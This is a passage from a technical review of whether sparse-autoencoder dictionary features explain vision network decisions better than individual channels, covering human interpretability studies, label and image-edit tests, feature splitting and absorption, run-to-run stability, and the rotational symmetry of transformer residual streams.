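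In earlier layers, removing a few features made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that these features were active in every picture, and suspect that they represent the layer's average activation. FaCT's ranking still did best when they kept these features in place. But a feature that is always active can receive a large and exact share of a class score without identifying any concept in the picture.

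The shared dictionary was most useful for the basketball picture, which the network had classified as volleyball. Features that seemed to represent a ball, sports jerseys and bare limbs contributed to both classes, while others contributed to only one. The contributions are exact, but someone again named the features by looking at example pictures. The researchers acknowledge that some of FaCT's features have no clear meaning.

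## Do people understand dictionary features better than channels?

In FaCT's small user study, people found dictionary features easier to interpret than channels. But people can feel sure of an explanation and still learn very little from it, so larger studies give participants a task with a right answer.

### Choosing the image that belongs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the test that most later studies have adapted. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating images, without having to name what they have in common. Guessing would be correct 50% of the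 time.

The first experiment tested ten people on channels of GoogLeNet. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the channel. With no examples, their accuracy was close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on these networks did no better than lay participants. Accuracy with photographs was 73% when people saw one strongly activating example and 91% when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to find an upper limit on performance. Even so, they were often surprised that people identified the right image and couldn't explain how people did it.

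Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test on 767 units from nine networks, including units in the feed-forward blocks of vision transformers. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% across the networks, and none of the newer ones beat GoogLeNet. They had thought larger networks might do better because they have room to give more concepts their own channel.

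Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50. They drew the new images from the 99th percentile of a channel's activations instead of from the very top, and accuracy dropped sharply. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the slightly weaker images should have shown the same pattern. People had learned what a channel's strongest images had in common, but not much about how it responded to other images. The researchers also acknowledged that their approach assumes each concept lies along a single unit. Their main support for this assumption was that people did better than chance.

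The follow-up *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a model of how similar two images look to people. It scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. Most networks had plenty of interpretable units, and the differences between networks came mainly from the very uninterpretable ones. If those units are channels that mix concepts, a low average score could mean that a network's concepts are hard to recognise, or only that they share channels.

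### Channels against matched dictionary features

In the 2026 version of their study, Colin and colleagues tested both kinds of unit in three experiments. They recruited 481 people online and report results from the 392 who completed the experiments successfully. Each person saw either only channels or only dictionary features.

They paired each of 160 channels with a dictionary feature. Half of the channels came from 43 layers of ResNet50 and half from 11 layers of VGG16. For each channel, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and applied CRAFT to the whole layer's activations for those images, which produced ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. They argued that picking the direction that mattered most to the network's predictions would have been unfair, because they hadn't chosen the channels that way.

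Each of these features therefore describes one common ingredient of a single channel's top images. Colin and colleagues didn't test the other nine directions, though a full account of the channel might need several of them. They also left dictionaries learned from a whole layer to future work, so their results don't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders with thousands of features.

Example images for a feature were found by ranking only the 2,900 images collected for its channel: the 2,500 that activated the channel most and the 400 that activated it least. A feature's examples were therefore likely to activate the channel strongly too, which may have made them look more alike. But the restriction could also exclude other images in the dataset that activated the feature more strongly, so it isn't clear whether it favoured features or channels.

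The first experiment followed the original test and revealed a flaw in it. In one trial, the weakly activating images made it obvious that the channel did not detect monkeys, so participants could rule out one of the new images and pick the other without knowing what the channel did detect. For the second experiment, the researchers matched the two groups of examples by category. They searched the 400 least activating images for nine with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones, and used broader WordNet categories where necessary. The third experiment repeated this on VGG16.

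| Experiment | Dictionary features | Channels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

The margin of error on each accuracy is about 1.5 points, and all three differences are statistically significant. They look larger if we allow for guessing. Suppose a person recognises the pattern in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, so that

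accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2.

In the second experiment, k is then 52% for channels and 70% for dictionary features. In VGG16 it is 54% and 63%.

The researchers also report that the advantage of dictionary features grows with depth. Accuracy for these features rose in later layers of both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For channels, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. This fits the idea that deep layers hold clear concepts that single channels mix together. But a significant correlation for features and a non-significant one for channels don't establish that the two correlations differ. If we treat the channels and features as independent samples of about 80 each, a standard test of the difference gives z ≈ 1.7 for ResNet50 and z ≈ 1.0 for VGG16, both below the usual threshold of 1.96.

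### Why the better network depends on the unit

With matched categories, people did about equally well on the two networks' channels, scoring 76.2% for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16. On dictionary features, they scored higher for ResNet50 (85.1%) than for VGG16 (81.5%). Comparing the networks only by their channels would therefore miss this difference. The automated scores from 2024 were slightly higher for VGG16's units (89.27%) than for ResNet50's (87.40%).

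Colin and colleagues explain this by how far each network spreads its concepts over channels. They measure the spread with an axis-alignment score. For a direction d in a layer with n channels, the score is

H(d) = (√n − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of d. A single channel scores 1, and a direction with equal weight on every channel scores 0. For the toy direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the weights add up to 1.4 and the length is 1, so the score is (1.73 − 1.4)/0.73 ≈ 0.45.

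The directions that CRAFT found averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. The difference is statistically clear but small, and both networks are far from having one concept per channel. In a layer with 512 channels, a direction would score 0.45 if it weighted 166 channels equally and ignored the rest, and 0.40 if it did the same with 195. Real directions have uneven weights, so these counts only give a sense of scale.

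If ResNet50 spreads each concept across more channels than VGG16 does, each of its channels is more likely to mix several concepts. Its channels would then be harder to interpret even if its concepts were clearer than VGG16's. Testing dictionary features instead of channels partly removes this disadvantage.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The evidence comes from only two networks, which were tested with different groups of people and on layers that were spread differently. The p-value for ResNet50's lead on dictionary features, 0.016, matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Colin and colleagues also treat the lower alignment score as a sign of more superposition, but a layer can score low without any superposition. For example, the rotated layer for fur and wheels described earlier would score 0.

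### A test that people can pass by elimination

Four of the same researchers later measured how well people can do by ruling images out. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the original test on units of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, the 25,000th of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what activates it. They kept the weakly activating examples the same.

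Participants should have scored 50%, the level of chance, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%). So the 79% score for ResNet-50's channels in the original test is 29 points above chance, but about 19 points above what people scored with almost no positive evidence.

The baselines also differ between networks, so we can't rank the networks by raw accuracy. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own, so *Capability ≠ Interpretability* concludes that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on subtraction being the right correction. ResNet-50 could score at most 40 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 could score 46.4 above its own. As a share of that maximum, the two networks' results are nearly equal, at 57.5%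 and 56.9%.

Nobody has measured the baseline for dictionary features. Within one network, the comparison with channels is fair only if elimination helps equally with both, and it may not, because the two kinds of unit come with different weakly activating images. We can work out how unequal the baselines would have to be to explain the whole gap. With a baseline b in place of pure guessing, the earlier formula becomes

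accuracy = k + (1 − k)b.

In the first ResNet50 experiment, a baseline of b = 0.6 and an accuracy of 78.8% give a recognition rate of k = 0.47 for channels. If people recognised dictionary features no more often than channels, the baseline would have to be 69% for them to reach 83.5% accuracy. This is possible, but a nine-point difference in baseline would be large for two sets of images drawn from the same pools.

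The category matching offers better evidence. It should have made elimination harder, yet the gap between features and channels grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so elimination is unlikely to be the main reason for the advantage. Colin and colleagues looked through the matched trials and found that the matching had only partly worked, so even the later accuracies are probably somewhat too high as measures of understanding.

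### Pointing and describing instead of choosing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also introduces two tasks that don't involve ruling out a wrong image. Participants see a synthetic image and nine photographs that activate a feature, with a heatmap of where the feature is active in each photograph. They then either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph or write a short description of the feature.

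The first task compares the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let r be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and r_μ the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 · r/r_μ if r is below r_μ, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (r − r_μ)/(1 − r_μ) otherwise.

If 80% of the pixels lie below the average (r_μ = 0.8), a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. The study treats 0.5 as chance, but a click at a random position scores 0.75 − 0.5·r_μ on average, or 0.35 in this example. The scale thus penalizes features that are active in a small area.

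For the second task, the researchers use CLIP to measure how well a description matches crops around the feature's most active regions. They call this measure plausibility, and unrelated descriptions and images score about 0.19. They also compute how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agree.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the final representations of six vision transformers. For each of 559 photographs from different categories, they picked the three features with the highest gradient × input for the model's prediction. The table gives median scores, except for confidence, which is an average on a scale from 1 to 5. The click scores are percentages, so 50 corresponds to 0.5 in the formula. The first two models learned from labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

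| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The results come from 377 people. The four models trained without class labels all scored worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size, on the click task and on both measures of the descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest click score and agreement. Models whose features were active in small, concentrated areas scored better on the click task (rank correlation 0.91), but six models is a small sample for a correlation.

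Every score in the table is for dictionary features. The study set channels aside from the start, on the grounds that they often mix concepts. Apart from the elimination experiment, its only data on channels seem to come from a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, run to find out how many units and trials a stable average requires. The pilot's average score was 0.5555, but there is no matching score for dictionary features to compare it with. These experiments therefore show that some transformers have much clearer dictionary features than others, but not that any of the features are clearer than channels.

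### Generated images, with a model as the rater

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the two kinds of unit using generated images instead of photographs. A diffusion model produces realistic images by removing noise step by step, and their method steers each step to activate the chosen unit more strongly. They applied it to a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3, with 100 randomly sampled neurons and 100 features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder.

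A rater saw four images for each unit and scored how clearly they shared a concept, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Unit | Average score | Units scoring above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Dictionary features | 2.90 | 74% |

This gap is much larger than in the tests with people, but the only rater was GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI. In another experiment in the same study, which compared ways of generating images, four people rated only dictionary features. On images from the same method, their average was about 2.9, close to GPT-5.4's, though individual averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. This suggests that GPT-5.4's scores for features were reasonable on average, but no person checked its scores for neurons.

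The samples of features and neurons may not have been comparable either. Zhou and colleagues describe the 100 features in the experiment with people as randomly chosen "high-activation" ones. GPT-5.4's average in that experiment was also 2.90, so the comparison with neurons may have used the same features. The paper doesn't report how strongly the generated images activated the units, so some of the neurons' images could be vague because the steering worked less well for them. The result agrees with the human experiments about which kind of unit is clearer, but it is weak evidence about how much clearer.

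### How large is the advantage?

The best estimate from tests with people is that dictionary features raise accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points over channels. People still reached nearly 79% accuracy with ResNet50's channels, against a baseline of 60%, so they recognise something in a good share of them. Explaining a decision with channels will often show a pattern that others can see, though less often than explaining it with dictionary features.

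Accuracy may understate how much channels mix concepts. Suppose a channel's nine examples show five clocks and four cauliflowers, and the two new photographs show a clock and a beach. Almost anyone would pick the clock, so accuracy would be high even though neither "clock" nor "cauliflower" is the right name for the channel. Mixing lowers accuracy only when the examples are too varied for people to see a pattern. Dictionary features could therefore have a larger advantage than accuracy suggests when the task is to find one name that fits, which attribution requires.

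Strongly activating examples can make both channels and dictionary features look easier to understand than they are. Colin and colleagues didn't try the harder version of the test, which uses slightly less activating images, on dictionary features, but there is some reason to think people would do worse on those too. When Zhou and colleagues generated images for one dictionary feature at increasing levels of activation, the weaker ones showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, and the strongest showed a tennis ball. A person who saw only the strongest would call it a ball feature and misread many of the pictures in which it is weakly active.

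Random directions would have been a useful third condition in the human experiments. Szegedy and colleagues had found that the top images for random directions were about as coherent as those for channels, so people might achieve some of their accuracy on both channels and dictionary features with almost any direction.

To explain a decision, a unit must matter to it as well as be recognisable. Colin and colleagues checked this by computing gradient × input for the channel and the dictionary feature in each pair, on the images that activated them most. In ResNet50 the average difference was 0.0002 and not significant. In VGG16 it was 0.002 in favour of the dictionary features, which was significant, but the researchers don't report the average importance, so it is hard to say whether 0.002 is a lot. The clearer features were at least no less important than the channels they came from. However,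 participants only had to match images, not predict how a class score would change if the pattern they had recognised were missing.

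## Are dictionary features reliable enough to replace channels?

A dictionary feature that stands for striped breasts should be active on birds that have them. It should also become active when someone adds stripes to a plain bird and changes nothing else. Klotz and colleagues tested for both in 2026. The first test matches features to labels, as Network Dissection did for channels. The second is a causal test, like ablation, but it changes the image instead of the network.

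### Matching features to labelled birds and objects

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the vectors with which CLIP and DINOv2 summarise a whole image. One set of photographs showed birds with 312 annotated attributes, such as bill shape, and the other showed everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. For each image they recorded only whether a feature was on or off, then compared this with the labels using

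F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

P is the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute, and R is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature.

Suppose 100 birds have striped breasts. One feature is active on 40 of them, another is active on a different 40, and neither is active on any other bird. Each feature has P = 1 and R = 0.4, so its F1 score is 0.57. If we count the pair as on whenever either feature is on, R rises to 0.8 and F1 to 0.89. Klotz and colleagues built groups like this by repeatedly adding the feature that best covered what the group had missed. Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features for all four types of SAE. But the features have to complement each other. For one SAE trained on scenes, groups of up to ten scored 0.40 after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE, while the ten features with the best individual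 scores reached only 0.16.

Some concepts need several features to be on at once. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, proved that one ReLU feature can pick out a concept exactly only if a single flat boundary separates its examples from everything else. A concept surrounded by others needs several boundaries. In one SAE trained on DINOv3's image vectors, requiring five features to be on together raised the F1 score for "tench", a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. However, the best match for 12 of the 15 concepts in the study (ten kinds of photograph and five star ratings of reviews) was a single feature of a TopK SAE. Whether a concept needs several features can therefore depend on the type of SAE as well as the concept.

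All the SAEs that Klotz and colleagues trained scored below linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors with labels for the tested attributes. Those labels make the classifiers' score a ceiling rather than a fair comparison, but the gap shows that the vectors contain information about these attributes that small groups of features don't isolate. Someone who already knows which concept to ask about may do better with a direction learned from labelled pictures.

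Some of the mismatches are easy to see. The top four pictures for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one had no visible ball. Features matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds that were orange underneath. None of the top four pictures for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts, probably because so few birds in the training photographs have them.

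### Changing one thing in the picture

A tennis feature can match "sports ball" well because balls and tennis courts often occur together. To separate such pairs, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs of scenes from which the generator had removed one kind of object. They then measured

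score = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change, from off (0) to on (1) or back, in the features matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. If an edit replaces plain breasts with spotted ones, the "spotted" group might switch on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" group switch off in 30%. If neither ever changes the wrong way, the score is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. The highest possible score is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove things.

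Trained SAEs responded to edits in the right direction, while an untrained SAE and random activations scored close to zero. But larger dictionaries could match the labels better while responding worse to edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On scenes, three of the four types of SAE also responded less well at the largest sizes. This is probably because a larger dictionary has more features that correlate with a label by chance or because of something that accompanies the labeled concept. Even untrained SAEs matched the labels better as they grew.

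Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This advice fits their CLIP results better than their DINOv2 results, where the decline was milder and one type of SAE responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes. What counts as moderate may also depend on the training images. They trained their SAEs on only small collections of images, and some SAEs reconstructed new bird pictures less accurately as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. FaCT's much larger dictionaries were trained on a more varied collection.

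The edits also changed the state of feature groups matched to unedited attributes, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, and some of the changes may come from faulty edits, since they estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs contain errors. But these rates are still a noticeable amount of noise when explaining a single decision.

### Common scores that disagree

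Few vision researchers have tested an SAE by editing images. More often they report a score that needs no labels. Klotz and colleagues checked whether three such scores could distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one. A monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, barely differed between the two. A score based on predicting attributes from features distinguished them on scenes but not on birds. The third score measures whether images with similar vectors stay close together after encoding, and the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones. This is less surprising given that a random linear map roughly preserves distances.

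In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. They also adapted a method from language models for testing whether a description of a feature can predict its activity. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model caption each square. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature and proposed a concept. It then used that concept and the captions of ten more images to guess how active the feature was in each square. The description score is the correlation between these guesses and the real activations.

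| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Variance explained | Monosemanticity score | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, had the best descriptions but the lowest monosemanticity scores, so someone choosing between these SAEs would reach opposite conclusions depending on the score. Only three pairs of scores had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from the one expected. For example, SAEs with fewer active features had dictionary directions that overlapped more, although the usual argument for SAEs relies on sparse features and nearly perpendicular directions going together.

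The low values partly reflect the SAEs in the study. These SAEs had half or a fifth of their features active at once, which is far from sparse, while FaCT's dictionaries usually had well under 1% active. The monosemanticity scores also come from SAEs trained on image patches. SAEs trained on whole-image vectors had earlier scored roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

To check the description score, Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to do the language model's task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87), which is encouraging but very imprecise. The model also scored higher than the people, with 0.66 and 0.88 on the two features against their averages of 0.51 and 0.63.

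A low description score doesn't distinguish an unclear feature from a clear one that the captioning model failed to mention, such as a texture. The score may also be low because the grid cut an object in half or because the language model tended to use generic words in its descriptions. The captions do carry some of the information, since shuffling them reduced the score for one SAE from 0.35 to about zero.

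Zhang and Wang found that, in language models, the features with the largest share of the activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. The ten most frequently active features typically made up about 8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. If this also holds in vision, a dictionary could score well on average even if the features at the top of an attribution list were among its hardest to interpret.

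### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can split one concept into several features, which researchers call feature splitting. It might have separate features for short, long and curly fur, and a dog with a patchy coat could activate all three. No single score then shows how much the fur mattered, just as when a concept is spread over many channels.

Splitting can come from the training objective instead of the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with exactly two clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two features. An SAE may therefore split fur into three kinds because doing so lowers this sum, even if the network never distinguishes them.

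In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on inputs where a more specific one is active. A visual version of an example in the survey by Shi and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose "bird" adds (1, 0) to a layer's activations and "flamingo" adds a further (0, 1), so a sparrow gives (1, 0) and a flamingo gives (1, 1). One dictionary keeps the two directions separate. In the other, the flamingo feature has the direction (1, 1), and the encoder for the bird feature subtracts the second channel from the first, so the bird feature is 0 for a flamingo.

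| Picture | Separate: bird, flamingo | Absorbed: bird, flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Flamingo | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both pictures perfectly, but absorption lowers the total strength for the flamingo from 2 to 1. Even if every direction must have length 1, the total is 1.41, which is still below 2, so a sparsity penalty still leads towards absorption. If a class score equals the first channel, "bird" contributes 1 for both pictures in the separate dictionary. In the absorbed one, "bird" contributes nothing for the flamingo picture and "flamingo" contributes 1. Someone comparing the two explanations would think the network had used different evidence.

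Shi and colleagues review measurements of absorption in trained models, all of them from language models. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a feature specific to that word influenced the model's spelling instead. Average absorption rates reached about 35%, although they depend on thresholds set by hand. Zhang and colleagues re-examined the same task and found that the specific features were rarely subsets of the general one. About half of the words that activated them did not begin with the letter. In TopK SAEs, the general feature usually had a positive value but was excluded because other features had higher values. So absorption may sometimes be a competition between overlapping features, without a hierarchy like bird and flamingo.

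A feature can also match a concept's direction but never activate for that concept. In the earlier example of two concepts in one dimension, a cat added +1 and a car −1. A dictionary direction of +1 has a cosine of 1 with the cat and −1 with the car. Researchers often ignore the sign when they match directions, so they would count the car as found, but a feature with a ReLU stays at zero for every car. Its attribution would also be zero, even though pushing the activations backwards along its direction would make the network detect a car.

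Bal (2026) measured how often a dictionary feature matches a concept's direction but fails to fire when the concept is present (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*). In a toy network that stored 22 concepts in eight dimensions, every concept matched a dictionary direction with a cosine of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. Yet 2 of the 22 matched features never fired for their concept in a well-trained SAE, and 17 never did in a degraded one. Some failed because they pointed in the opposite direction to their concept, and others because of competition between TopK features. In the language model GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts had a match by a looser standard, and one of those seven features did not fire for its concept. These samples are too small to estimate a rate for vision models, but checking that a matched feature fires is easy in any model.

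### Two runs, two dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the second most important feature for the class "rabbit" in one run had no close match in another, where the closest direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Explanations based on the two runs would therefore differ, even though the network was the same.

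One study measured stability by pairing the features of two dictionaries so that their average cosine similarity was as high as possible. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5, which the study interpreted, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts reappearing and half being new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature had a partner about 60 degrees away, in which case hardly any feature would be dependable. Versions of NMF were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately at the same sparsity.

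To make dictionaries more consistent between training runs, Fel and colleagues build every direction as a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. Such a direction, called an archetype, stays within the part of the activation space that contains data. A relaxed version allows a small deviation and reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. They report that both versions agree much better between runs.

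Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the agreement comes from the starting point. The archetypal runs all began with the same directions, obtained by clustering the activations, so their dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung instead gave each run its own random start, using activations from the language model Pythia-160M, and found that the archetypal constraint made agreement worse. After 50 million tokens of text, the average cosine distance from a feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, where zero means perfect agreement.

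Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosines can mislead when activations lie far from zero. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. For cluster centres from DINOv2, subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine from about 0.30 to zero. Fel and colleagues say they standardised the activations, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

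The experiment with independent starts used only a language model, so it doesn't settle what would happen in a vision model. But the original evidence doesn't establish that the constraint stabilises the dictionary. Starting from the same clusters still helps two researchers get the same dictionary, but their agreement is then no longer a sign that the features belong to the network.

Groups of features may be more stable than single features. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappeared between runs carried most of the useful signal, and that the others changed individually but lay in subspaces that reappeared. This work also seems to concern text. If the findings hold for images, they would suggest adding up the contributions of related features before comparing two runs.

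### Random directions again

Channels passed an important test when random rotations reduced the number of nameable coordinates in AlexNet. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) put dictionary features to a similar test in language models. It kept the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or stopped the dictionary directions from turning more than about 37 degrees, and trained everything else. The table gives Shi and colleagues' summary of the results.

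| Test | Trained SAE | Random or restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

When the tests used five features to detect a concept, the gap grew to between 3% and 8% of the trained SAE's score. So good results on such tests are weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. An experiment with artificial data, in which activations combined 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, supports this. Two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the directions. A third type found 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, so SAEs don't always fail this way.

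Learned directions can still be useful despite these results. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, a random decoder did much worse than a trained one when researchers tried to control which name a language model used to complete a sentence. In vision, the image edits of Klotz and colleagues clearly separated trained from untrained SAEs. However, no part of their untrained SAE had learned from the data, so it is a weaker baseline than an SAE with random directions and trained thresholds. Testing that stronger baseline on the edited bird images would show how much the learned directions themselves contribute.

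### Concepts that form a curve

Some properties have no natural direction. A curve's orientation, for example, can take any value around a full circle. Suppose a layer stores the angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ). Two axes describe every orientation exactly, but an SAE whose feature strengths can't be negative needs at least three directions to cover the circle. With four, pointing right, up, left and down, a curve at 45 degrees requires two features of strength 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. If the dictionary also has a direction at 45 degrees, one feature of strength 1 is enough. An SAE trained with a sparsity penalty therefore tends to cover the circle with many narrow features.

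In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two ways an SAE can capture a curved set of activations, or manifold. A compact group of features can together span the manifold, or features can tile it, each responding to a small part. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, they found mostly tiling with overlapping features. They could separate the feature groups for colours, days and temperatures using statistics on which features fired together, but not using the similarity of the features' directions.

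Channels can also divide a circular property, such as orientation, into ranges. The ten curve detectors in GoogLeNet each respond to a limited range of orientations, with gaps that a later SAE partly filled. Each detector is easy to name, but "curve at 45 degrees" is an arbitrary range of a continuous property. If neighbouring features share the evidence for one curve, their individual scores also depend on how the dictionary divides the orientations. The contribution of the whole group depends less on this division, so it is the better number to report when the concept is orientation itself.

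### The comparison with channels

A channel needs no extra training, and its activation is exactly what the next layer receives. Anyone who applies the same attribution method to the same network and picture gets the same channel scores. Dictionary features reconstruct the activations only approximately, and they depend on the data, dictionary size, sparsity setting and random initialization. If the data contain no purple birds, the dictionary may have no feature for them, but the network's channels that respond to purple exist regardless of which pictures the researcher collected.

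But a score can be reproducible and still misleading, like the "clock" score for the handcart picture. Channels can also change when someone retrains the network, although this doesn't matter when explaining a decision by one particular network.

The tests with labels, edits and captions have so far revealed faults only in dictionary features. Neither Klotz and colleagues nor Chiaburu and colleagues report scores for the models' own channels, so a poor result for an SAE doesn't mean that channels would have done better. In the tests where people compared the two directly, dictionary features did slightly better. SAE features also aren't the only units that need to be grouped, since Fong and Vedaldi's best outlines combined several channels.

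Keeping one dictionary fixed for all comparisons, adding up related features, and repeating the analysis with other random starts can reduce the risks of explaining decisions with a dictionary. Studies of stability have mostly compared feature directions. A more informative test would be to explain the same dog picture with five dictionaries and check whether fur receives roughly the same total attribution each time, even if one dictionary has a single fur feature and another has three.

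## Does the answer differ in vision transformers?

Colin and colleagues compared channels with dictionary features in two convolutional networks, where a ReLU gives the channel axes a special role. In a vision transformer, "channels" could mean either the hidden coordinates inside the feed-forward blocks or the coordinates of the vector that runs between the blocks. Gurnee and colleagues' argument from language models favours the hidden coordinates.

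### The residual stream and the hidden layer

A vision transformer passes a vector for each image patch through all its blocks. Each attention block and feed-forward block takes its input from this vector through a linear map and adds its output back to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. An extra vector, the class token, doesn't correspond to any patch but collects information from the patches through attention. In many models, the classifier uses only the final value of the class token.

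Leaving normalisation aside, a feed-forward block changes the stream x to

x′ = x + W_out · GELU(W_in · x).

Suppose someone rotates the stream by Q and adjusts the block's weights to match. The new output is

Qx + QW_out · GELU(W_inQᵀ · Qx) = Q(x + W_out · GELU(W_in · x)),

which is the old output, rotated. Attention blocks also read and write through linear maps, so the same adjustment works throughout the network, and the classifier can undo the rotation at the end. The predictions stay the same, although every coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of the old ones.

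The hidden values GELU(W_in · x), which researchers usually call neurons, are unchanged. GELU rules out the same rotation for them, as ReLU does for channels.

Layer normalisation, which transformers apply to the residual stream before each block, does little to single out the stream's individual axes. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Subtracting the mean singles out only the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which is not one of the axes. Dividing by the standard deviation treats all other directions alike, and the next linear map can absorb the learned weights.

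### What the optimiser adds

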